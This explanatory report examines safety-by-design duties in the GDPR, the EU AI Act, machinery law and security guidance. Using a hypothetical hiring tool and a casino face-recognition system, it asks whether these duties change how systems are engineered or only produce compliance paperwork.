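# Safety-by-design duties in AI regulation: what the laws require and whether engineering changed

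## What "by design" means and how to tell a changed design from a document

A by-design duty is a legal duty to build a protection into a system during development, rather than adding it later or leaving it to the user. Lawmakers have written such duties for personal data, software security and online services, and the European Union (EU) extended them to artificial intelligence in its AI Act of 2024. Older rules mostly punish harm after it happens or require companies to disclose what they do. A by-design duty applies earlier, when engineers decide what a product collects, how it behaves by default, and what it won't do. Regulators can check fairly easily whether a company has filed the paperwork that goes with such a duty, but finding out whether its engineers built anything differently takes more work.

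Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In testing, its engineers find that the ranking relies on applicants' postcodes, which correlate with ethnic background closely enough to push some groups down the list. They could remove the postcode, retrain the model and check that no other input has the same effect. Alternatively, they could leave the model unchanged and write a memo that rates the risk as "medium" and advises employers to read the rankings with care. The company can show that it paid attention to the problem in either case, but only the first option changes how applicants are ranked.

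### The engineering order: design, guard, warning

Safety engineers ranked these two answers long ago, in their work on machines and weapons. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, a manufacturer must first eliminate a hazard or, where that is impossible, minimise the risk through design. The manufacturer must then take protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally tell users about any risk still left. Manufacturers must apply these principles "in the order given", and the machinery rules that the regulation replaces had the same order. For an industrial press, engineers would first look for a mechanism that cannot crush a hand, then fit a guard, and then add a warning label.

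The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an older standard for military systems, has four steps, in order: design, safety devices, warning devices such as alarms, and procedures and training. A written warning, which falls under the last step, may not be the only measure against a hazard that could kill or severely injure someone unless the authority managing the purchase grants a specific waiver. The contractor must document any significant risk that remains and its reasons for not resolving it. The successor standard, 882E, keeps the order and, according to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, lists the options by decreasing effectiveness.

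Removing a hazard ranks above warning about it because a warning works only if people read it, understand it and act on it every time. The ranking also applies to software, but removing an input from a statistical model, unlike removing a blade, may not remove the hazard. A hiring tool that no longer sees an applicant's postcode may recover much the same information from the applicant's school. Engineers therefore need to test the system after changing its design.

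### Where the idea came from, and what it asks of engineers

Engineers were building privacy into systems well before any legislator required it. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* traces the practice to the cryptographer David Chaum, who worked out in the early 1980s how people could send messages and make payments without revealing who they were. Researchers came to call such methods privacy-enhancing technologies, meaning techniques that eliminate or reduce personal data while the system still does its job. By 1997 German law required designers of equipment for online services to make it collect as little personal data as possible, or none. An engineer following that rule has to decide which fields the database holds and whether each transaction must include the person's identity.

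Ann Cavoukian, then the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, made this practice into a programme. Accounts of the timing differ. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, credit her with proposing "privacy by design" in the 1990s. Dewitte attributes the term to Peter Hope-Tindall, whose company later registered it as a trademark, and dates Cavoukian's influence from 2009, when she set out seven principles. As Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, explains them, they ask a company to:

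1. act before a privacy harm occurs, instead of offering remedies afterwards;
2. make privacy the default, so that a person who does nothing keeps it;
3. embed privacy in the architecture of the system and in business practice;
4. keep full functionality, and reject unnecessary trade-offs between privacy and other aims;
5. secure data from collection to destruction;
6. keep the workings visible, so that others can verify the company's promises independently;
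7. put the individual's interests first, with strong defaults, proper notice and usable options.

Some of these principles are much easier to check than others. Anyone can test the second by opening a new account and looking at what it shares. The first is largely a matter of management, including commitment "at the highest levels". Under the third, Cavoukian wants companies to publish detailed impact assessments (written analyses of a system's risks to people and the measures against them), so documents were part of the idea from the start. The fourth is the most doubtful, because a hiring tool that stops using an input may well lose some accuracy.

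The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010), issued at a meeting in Jerusalem, encouraged organisations to adopt the principles and invited commissioners to work them into national legislation. Cavoukian sponsored the resolution, according to *Landmark Resolution passed to preserve the Future of Privacy* (2010), a news release from her office, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The resolution was not binding, but Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, created a binding and more general duty.

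Software makers had long shipped products with security flaws and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and agencies from six other countries urged manufacturers to take on that burden. Much of their advice is concrete enough to be visible in code. They advised developers to prefer programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory error, and to use parameterized queries, which keep user input separate from the database command so that an attacker cannot insert instructions.

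The same campaign emphasizes default settings, meaning how a product behaves if the user changes nothing. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* urges manufacturers to eliminate default passwords. Inside Privacy's *CISA publishes international guidance on implementing security by design* explains that manufacturers usually write "hardening guides" that tell customers how to make a product secure. The agencies want them to ship the secure configuration instead and write a "loosening guide" about the risks of relaxing it, which would put the protection in the product rather than the manual. The agencies also recommend regular executive meetings, awards for secure work and written roadmaps, none of which changes a product by itself. An expanded edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, from October 2023, extends the principles to AI systems.

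Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began a similar effort in 2018 for abuse and harmful content on online services. Its *Safety by Design* (2019) sets out principles of provider responsibility, user empowerment and transparency. Most of the engineering measures fall under user empowerment: setting safety tools to their most protective level by default, building in prompts at the moment of risk, and evaluating every feature before release. Most of the eight steps under provider responsibility involve roles, procedures or documents, such as named accountable staff, protocols for dealing with police, and impact assessments. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, acknowledges in *Safety by Design* that "principles themselves do not lead to tangible change." Howell's *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* (2026) nonetheless describes the principles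 as a foundation of Australia's minimum age rules for social media and of the regulator's own culture.

Human oversight is a different kind of by-design duty, because the engineer has to build something that another person will use well. The Machinery Regulation sets out this duty in detail for autonomous mobile machinery. A remote supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and surroundings, receive alerts about danger, and be able to stop the machine or bring it to a safe state. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is switched off. Designers must also avoid giving operators "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is sensible because people are poor at monitoring something that nearly always works.

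The European Union does not let manufacturers treat the human as the main safeguard. Emergency stops may back up other protective measures but may not replace them, and an autonomous machine's control system must perform the safety functions itself even while a supervisor is giving orders. Human oversight therefore comes after design and addresses the risks that remain. The AI Act separately requires human oversight for sensitive uses such as hiring, where the danger is a wrong judgement about a person and there may be no moving part to stop. The engineer of a hiring tool would have to let a recruiter see what drove a ranking and overrule it.

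### Four outcomes

All four traditions call for a mix of engineering, organisation and paperwork. Sorting a company's responses to a duty into four outcomes makes it easier to compare the evidence across traditions.

| Outcome | What the company does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | Alters what the system does, collects, permits or refuses, in a way an outsider could in principle observe | Removes the postcode, so that two otherwise identical applicants from different districts now rank equally |
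| Process change | Alters how it works, for instance through a new review step or role; the system may or may not change | Adds a fairness review before each release |
| Document-only compliance | Produces a policy, assessment or report and leaves the system as it was | Files the memo |
| Withdrawal | Takes the product or feature off the market, everywhere or in one place | Stops selling the ranking feature in the EU |

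A notice on the screen counts as a document unless the system behaves differently because of it. A consent banner, for example, is a design change only if refusing consent stops the tracking. A new review step counts as a process change until someone can identify a release that it altered or blocked. Withdrawing a product resembles the first step of the engineering order because it stops the product from harming anyone, but the company has not built a safer version, users lose the product's benefits, and the company may bring back the old design. A design change also doesn't guarantee a benefit. If the retrained model now relies on applicants' schools, the vendor has changed its system without making the applicants better off.

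### What documents can do

Documents can be useful even though some document-only compliance deserves criticism. One way they help is by forcing a decision. A manager who must sign a statement that a ranking disadvantages some groups, and explain why the company is shipping it anyway, may prefer to fix the ranking. The US military rule on documenting unresolved risks works this way, since the contractor must also send its reasons to the authority paying for the work.

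The other job is to make inspection possible. In *I v. Finland*, a case that Dewitte discusses, a woman had received treatment for HIV at the hospital where she worked, and complained that colleagues had been able to read her file. The hospital's register kept identities for only the five most recent consultations of a file, so she could not prove unlawful access, and the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her. The register's failure to keep older identities was itself a design flaw. EU machinery law now requires manufacturers whose autonomous machines use software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, in case an authority asks for it.

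Logs from a running system are better evidence of its design than a written policy. Borovits, Tamburri and van den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies and cited large-scale research on mobile software that found widespread mismatches between the code and the stated policies. They also found that accounts of privacy governance describe roles and procedures more often than they test whether a policy is implemented in the running system. A privacy policy or an impact assessment is therefore weak evidence about a product until someone has checked it against the product.

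### Did the law cause the change?

Even when a design has clearly changed, it can be hard to tell whether the law caused the change. If the vendor drops postcodes in the month a new law takes effect, the reason may be the law, a large customer's demand, or a discovery that postcodes never predicted good hires. Privacy engineering is decades older than the GDPR, so some of what companies now present as compliance would probably exist without the regulation. Borovits and colleagues cite industry reports in which firms pursue reputation and more reliable products alongside compliance, and a company with several motives seldom records which was decisive.

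In the American security campaign, companies promised changes that no law required. According to CISA's campaign page, *Secure by Design*, over 200 software makers had pledged a good-faith effort towards seven security goals. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300 by April 2025. The prospect of law may still have played a part, since a firm might sign a voluntary pledge to avoid a binding rule. Cybersecurity Dive reported that executives had resisted the firmer commitments in CISA's original version because they worried that the agency was in effect trying to regulate software security.

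Comparisons over time can also miss changes that companies make in anticipation of a law. If a company changes its product a year before the deadline, measurements that start at the deadline will show no effect. Comparing users covered by the law with users elsewhere is often better, but it only works if the two groups get different versions of the product. The link is clearest when a regulator orders a specific change and the company then makes it. Without such evidence, it is safer to write that a change followed a law than that the law caused it.

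### Kinds of evidence

Regulators' decisions are the most authoritative record of particular failures, and sometimes of the remedy, but they are a poor guide to how common those failures are because they leave out companies that nobody investigated. Michelakaki and Barros Vale analysed 92 cases on the GDPR's by-design duty, 82 from data protection authorities (the public bodies that enforce the law) and ten from courts, but they chose the cases they found most important from a larger pool. Most authorities were also reluctant to say what an adequate measure would have been, so other engineers have little to copy. Histories of a single product or company can trace a decision from the complaint to the code, but each covers only one case.

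Audits and counts cover many companies at once, but they usually check whether a required document exists and is complete, which is little evidence about the system it describes. Researchers can measure a product's behaviour directly, for example by recording what a website sends to advertisers before and after a rule takes effect, but these measurements don't show the company's motive. In surveys, developers can explain their reasons, though they may describe the practice they would like to have instead of the one they follow. In laboratory studies, researchers watch what developers build when given a privacy or security task, but a short exercise lacks the deadlines and managers of a real project. Experiments on human overseers can test whether a person catches a machine's mistakes, though participants usually have less at stake than a recruiter or a doctor.

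The date of a piece of evidence matters as much as its kind. Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start in December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, and in August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components of regulated products. What companies do about these duties before then is preparation, which they can still revise or drop. Much of the evidence about how companies behave under a by-design duty already in force comes from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Any conclusion about AI systems drawn from that evidence is an inference from one body of law to another.

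## What the laws require of designers

Article 25 of the GDPR has bound organisations that handle personal data since 25 May 2018. The AI Act's design duties are newer and more numerous. Both laws mix firm commands with qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "feasible". These qualifiers determine how far a company must change its product and how easily an authority can prove that it has not done enough.

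### GDPR Article 25: the design limb and the default limb

Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that buys the applicant-ranking tool described earlier would normally be the controller for its applicants' data.

The design duty requires the controller to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put data protection principles into effect, and to build the necessary safeguards into the processing. The text gives pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) as an example of a measure, and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs) as an example of a principle. The duty applies when the controller chooses its means of processing and throughout the processing itself.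 An employer must therefore think about applicants' data when it selects the ranking tool and keep checking after the tool is installed.

The duty to protect data by default is narrower. Unless someone changes the settings, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, how it uses them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In particular, personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some action. A social network that made every new profile public at sign-up would break this rule.

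*Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) describes the design duty as largely about process and the default duty as more about results. The default duty also seems to apply without the qualifications that soften the design duty. Its scope is still open to some argument, because what is "necessary" depends on the purpose, and a controller that describes its purpose broadly can defend collecting more data.

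### State of the art, cost and risk

Under the design duty, the controller must take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Bygrave recounts that, during the drafting, the Commission and the Council wanted controllers to be able to consider cost, while the Parliament's version left it out.

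The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) rejects reading this list as a set of excuses for controllers. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued the guidelines as a consultation draft in November 2019 and adopted Version 2.0 (2020) the following October. In the draft, the board treats the state of the art as an obligation to keep up with the technology available on the market. A measure that once gave enough protection may stop doing so as technology advances, and a controller that fails to notice may fall out of compliance without changing anything.

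The board also reads the cost qualifier narrowly. Cost includes staff time as well as money. A controller may choose a cheaper measure if it is equally effective, but inability to pay is "no excuse for non-compliance". The measures must also become stronger as the danger to people grows.

The board treats effectiveness as central to the duty. Each measure must have an actual effect, so the board considers generic measures adopted "solely to document" compliance insufficient. It accepts that Article 25 prescribes no particular measure and that anything from advanced technology to basic staff training may qualify. To show that its measures work, a controller may use figures, such as a fall in complaints or faster replies to people who exercise their rights, or explain the reasoning behind its assessment. If it relies on an explanation, its proof is a document, and an authority that doubts the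 document still has to examine the system.

### The toolmaker gap

Article 25 binds controllers, but other companies often make the basic design decisions. A firm that develops ranking software and sells it to employers may never decide how those employers use applicants' data. The GDPR addresses such producers only in recital 78, part of its explanatory introduction, under which they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Bygrave points out that the design stage in Article 25 begins when a controller decides on its means of processing, which may be years after engineers designed the product. He also doubts that the article reaches the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, whose technical standards affect the handling of huge amounts of personal data.

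The drafters expected controllers to press their suppliers for better design. A controller may only use processors (companies that handle data on its behalf) that offer sufficient guarantees, and in theory it will also refuse to buy a badly designed tool. Bygrave is sceptical, because when he was writing few suppliers competed to sell privacy-protecting products and many controllers lacked the market power to demand them. The Parliament had proposed making data protection by design a condition of public tenders, but recital 78 of the final text only recommends that public buyers consider it.

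The gap is smaller in practice. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that a company may be a controller while it develops a product, before it becomes a processor for its customers. The ranking vendor would probably be a controller if it trained its model on real applicants' files and decided for itself how to use them. They also report a Polish case in which the authority found a controller in breach of Article 25 for failing to audit its processor. However, Article 25 does not cover a producer that never handles personal data.

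Bygrave expected the wording of Article 25 of the GDPR to cause as much trouble as its reach. He thought authorities would find it hard to impose stiff penalties for breaching such a general duty, and that engineers without legal training would struggle to understand it. He still saw value in the article because it keeps privacy in controllers' minds when they define what a system must do, and he thought it unreasonable to expect detailed engineering guidance from it. Michelakaki and Barros Vale mention the further defence that Article 25 only requires controllers to carry out obligations they already have under the rest of the GDPR.

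### Whom the AI Act binds, and from when

The AI Act places most of its design duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The maker of the ranking tool is therefore directly responsible for meeting them, even if it is based outside the EU. The employer, as the deployer, has separate duties about how it uses the tool.

A provider's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows the current list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this initial assessment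 itself, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A tool that ranks candidates would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Six days before the first of those dates, an amending law took effect. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July 2026 and its entry into force as 27 July. This Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates to:

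- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, and that need an outside assessment before sale.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the amendments, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. The European Parliament and Council (2026) justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which could significantly raise compliance costs. Other parts of the Act kept their dates. The amending law also added prohibitions on certain AI-generated sexual material, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

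A high-risk system that a provider lawfully placed on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This grace period covers the whole type and model, so the provider can keep selling new units of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but systems for private customers have no final deadline.

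This could discourage the changes the Act is meant to bring about. Suppose the vendor launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and discovers the postcode problem a year later. The tool stays outside the high-risk rules if the vendor leaves it alone, but if the vendor rebuilds the model and the rebuild counts as a significant change, it must meet all of those rules, including the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements before sale). The incentive to leave the tool alone has limits, because most software changes too often for many vendors to freeze a design for long, and the employer would still have duties under other laws.

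The amending law removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For certain other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties where the product's safety law already gives equal or better protection.

### Article 9: design before controls and information

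Article 9 comes closest to the safety engineers' order of design, guard and warning. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them both for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns after the system goes on sale, and adopts measures against the risks it has found. In choosing those measures, the provider must ensure:

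1. that it eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development;
2. that it applies mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, to risks it cannot eliminate;
3. that it gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 implies that companies must take these steps in order, because control measures are for risks that the provider "cannot" eliminate, but it does not say so expressly, as the Machinery Regulation does. The ranking vendor could not just write a memo about postcodes and advise employers to be careful, unless it could show that no feasible design change would remove or reduce the problem.

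The technical feasibility test is also worded more strictly than GDPR Article 25 because, unlike that article, it does not mention cost. Cost may still count, since providers may seek an "appropriate balance" between the requirements, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no scale for acceptability and does not specify who judges it, so the provider will usually judge it first. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information, so it would not make the vendor answer for an employer who reads a fair ranking and then rejects candidates out of prejudice.

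The rules on testing are firmer. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. It might require, for example, that two applicants who differ only in postcode receive the same rank in 99% of test pairs. The provider chooses the number, but having to choose it beforehand makes it harder to call a bad result acceptable afterwards.

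To test whether a ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, the vendor may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The amended Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the amending law's explanatory text, lawmakers introduced this permission early so that providers could prepare for the high-risk duties. A vendor can therefore lawfully run the test now, although the duty to run it starts in December 2027.

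### Article 14: oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. As in machinery law, this oversight is mainly meant to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

The provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This choice greatly affects the engineering required. One vendor might program a hiring tool to show which facts led to each ranking and let the recruiter reorder the list. Another might leave the interface unchanged and recommend in the manual that a senior recruiter review every tenth decision. The second vendor would still have to show that its system allows effective oversight, but the customer would do much of the work.

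Whatever the mix, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
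- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Some of these abilities correspond to visible features. An inspector can press the stop button and try to override a ranking. Awareness of automation bias corresponds less clearly to any one feature. A provider might display a sentence warning recruiters not to trust the tool too much, or it might hide the ranking until the recruiter has recorded an independent view. Both arguably help a person to "remain aware" of the tendency, but only hiding the ranking changes how the tool behaves. The article does not require the provider to show that either measure helps recruiters catch more of the tool's mistakes, although such evidence would help to prove that oversight is effective.

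Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing camera images with a database of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

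### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The Commission must encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, so the Act relies partly on measuring tools that others have yet to build.

To be robust, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also eliminate feedback loops that may carry bias forward, or reduce them as far as possible. For example, a ranking tool might recommend certain applicants, learn from the employer's decision to hire them, and then recommend more people like them.

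Article 15's cybersecurity requirements cover attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker might corrupt the data from which a model learns, tamper with a ready-made component, or craft an input that makes the model err, such as a CV with hidden text that raises its ranking. Providers must include measures against these attacks "where appropriate", which again leaves them to decide how much protection is enough, but a security tester can at least try an attack and see whether it works.

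The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use.

### Article 50: telling people, and marking the output

Article 50 applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, and most of it has been in force since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Deployers have their own duties, such as disclosing that an image, recording or video is a deepfake.

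Marking requires a change to the product, since someone has to write code that inserts the mark. The law is less definite about how good the mark must be. The provider's solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, considering the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Article 9 has no such cost qualifier. A label stored alongside an image file might pass a check of the original file but disappear when a user takes a screenshot. Whether the provider has to use a more durable mark depends on what is feasible at the time. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter what the user supplies, are exempt.

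Codes of practice may describe suitable marking techniques, but they have limited legal effect. Following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard (a type of European technical standard) creates one for the requirement it covers.

### Article 55: systemic risk

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception.

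Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

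The wording on mitigation is looser than in Article 9. A provider must "assess and mitigate" the risks, with no preference for design over later controls and no stated level of acceptable risk. It could argue that retraining a model so that it no longer gives dangerous instructions, placing a filter in front of it, or limiting who may use it is mitigation. Lawmakers may have wanted to leave room for methods that were still developing. The article gives little guidance on what a safe model would look like and leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which providers may use to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

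### Three types of duty

These duties fall into three types. An open standard sets a goal and leaves the means to the company, as with "appropriate measures" or an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A specific design rule requires or prohibits a particular product feature. For example, CISA urged software makers to eliminate default passwords, and a law banning them would be a specific design rule. A duty to publish or file requires a document, a registration or a report. Many provisions combine types, so the table sorts them by their main content.

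| Provision and who must comply | Duty | Applies from | Proof demanded | Sanction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 25(1), controller | Build effective data protection into the processing | 25 May 2018 | Evidence that the measures work; certification can help | Fine from a data protection authority | Open standard |
| GDPR Art. 25(2), controller | Process only necessary data by default; no unlimited access unless the person acts | 25 May 2018 | As above; outsiders can also check some settings | As above | Open standard, with a specific rule on access |
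| AI Act Art. 9, provider | Remove or reduce risks by design where feasible, then control them and inform deployers | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | Risk management records; tests against metrics set in advance | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Open standard |
| AI Act Art. 11, provider | Draw up technical documentation before sale | As for Art. 9 | The documentation, kept for ten years | As for Art. 9 | Duty to file |
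| AI Act Art. 12, provider | Build in automatic logging, with set contents for remote biometric identification | As for Art. 9 | A working log | As for Art. 9 | Specific design rule |
| AI Act Art. 14, provider | Enable effective human oversight | As for Art. 9 | Description of the oversight measures; the features themselves | As for Art. 9 | Open standard, with a two-person rule for biometric matches |
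| AI Act Art. 15, provider | Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | As for Art. 9 | Accuracy declared in the instructions | As for Art. 9 | Open standard |
| AI Act Art. 50(2), provider | Mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for earlier systems | A detectable mark | As for Art. 9 | Specific design rule, with an open standard for quality |
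| AI Act Art. 53, provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; publish a summary of its training content; adopt a copyright policy | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for earlier models | The documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, from the Commission | Duty to publish or file |
| AI Act Art. 55, provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, secure it and report incidents | As for Art. 53 | Records of testing; incident reports | As for Art. 53 | Open standard, with a duty to report |

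The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. For high-risk systems, the maximum for smaller companies is the lower amount. The same maximum applies whether a provider sells a dangerously inaccurate system or omits its name and address from the packaging. The authority must consider the gravity of the breach when it sets the fine, so the fines in these two cases should differ. But a missing document is much easier to prove than a dangerous inaccuracy, and an authority with few technical staff may be tempted to pursue missing documents first.

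Most of the duties on the list are open standards, and lawmakers had good reasons to prefer them. A single article must cover a ranking tool, an exam monitor and a system that sorts emergency calls, and a rule that named a technique would soon be out of date. The drawback, which Bygrave identified in Article 25, is that the more general a duty is, the harder it is for an authority to establish a breach. Specific rules appear mainly where lawmakers could picture a particular harm, such as staff detaining the wrong person after a false face match.

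### What an inspector can check

Suppose national law allows casinos to use face recognition to spot people barred from gambling, and an inspector visits one in 2028. The system counts as remote biometric identification, so all three types of duty apply.

She can check from her desk whether the provider has met its filing duties. It should have registered the system, drawn up the technical documentation and signed a declaration that the system meets the requirements. She can see within a day whether these exist and whether any required heading is missing, but she cannot learn from them whether the cameras recognise the right people.

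An inspector needs access to the running system to check the specific design rules. Under Article 12, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the result. With a test face enrolled in the database, she can walk past a camera and then check the log for the entry. If the log has no field for the people who verified the match, the provider has broken the rule and cannot use cost or the state of the art as a defense. If two names appear, she still cannot be sure that both people looked at the image. One may have clicked "confirm" because a colleague already had, and she would have to watch them work or interview them to find out.

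The open standard takes the most effort to enforce. If the system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000 and the casino admits 5,000 people a day, there will be a false alarm about every two days. The provider may say that this is an appropriate level of accuracy because two employees check every alarm. The inspector may answer that a rival product makes half as many mistakes, or that the errors mainly affect one ethnic group. To support either argument, she needs a suitable set of test images, someone who can run the test, and, because the Act sets no numerical limit, her own view on how many false alarms are too many.

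Her best starting point may be the accuracy figure the provider had to declare in its instructions. If the declared rate is one false match in 10,000 and her own test finds one in 1,000, she can show that the declaration is wrong before anyone has decided what level of accuracy was appropriate.

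## How a design duty turns into a file, and who predicted it

The accuracy figure an inspector starts from is one entry in a large file. To sell the ranking tool in the EU, its vendor must set up risk and quality management, document how it built the tool, assess the tool against the Act, sign a declaration, add a mark and register the product. These requirements don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so a vendor that follows them earlier is only preparing. Some of the steps need an engineer with access to the model, but a lawyer with a good template could complete others without running the tool. Scholars have warned since the 1990s that companies may settle for paperwork of this kind.

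### One hiring tool on its way to market

A design duty starts turning into a file at the risk management stage, under Article 9. Engineers have to find and fix the postcode problem, because that takes test data, a running model and some statistics. A lawyer can list the rights at stake, draft the policy on acceptable risk and record the decision. A lawyer could also fill in a plausible risk register without engineers, by entering "bias" as the risk and "periodic review" as the measure. Article 9's testing rules make this harder to do unnoticed, because a register without test results is visibly incomplete.

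Article 17 requires a quality management system, the written policies, procedures and instructions through which a company controls its own work. Its thirteen elements include procedures for design control and testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. This is a process change, and a lawyer or consultant can write most of it. Engineers then have to follow the procedures, but the ranking tool changes only if a procedure has consequences, for instance if design reviewers send a release back because of the postcode result.

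Engineers have to contribute more to the technical documentation. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* opens with the system's purpose, the provider's name, the version, and the other hardware and software with which the system interacts. A product manager could easily supply all of that. Later items cover the system's logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, an assessment of the human oversight measures, and tests for discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports. A lawyer can organize this material but needs the engineers to provide it. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

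Annex IV lists what the vendor must document about its system, which must separately meet the standard in Articles 9 to 15. The vendor could truthfully write that its tool uses postcodes, that this ranks some groups lower, and that management accepted the remaining risk. That file might fully satisfy Annex IV and also be the best available evidence that the vendor breached Article 9.

The next step is the conformity assessment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the two routes, internal control by the provider under Annex VI and assessment by an outside "notified body" under Annex VII. Hiring tools take the internal route. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process matches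 the documentation. The company that built the tool and wrote the file therefore also assesses the tool, largely by reading the file. A careless vendor could leave the whole assessment to its legal department instead of asking engineers to repeat the tests, as a careful one would.

The casino's face recognition system may get a stricter check. Because the system is biometric, its provider may choose the internal route only if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. That body can ask for more evidence and run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

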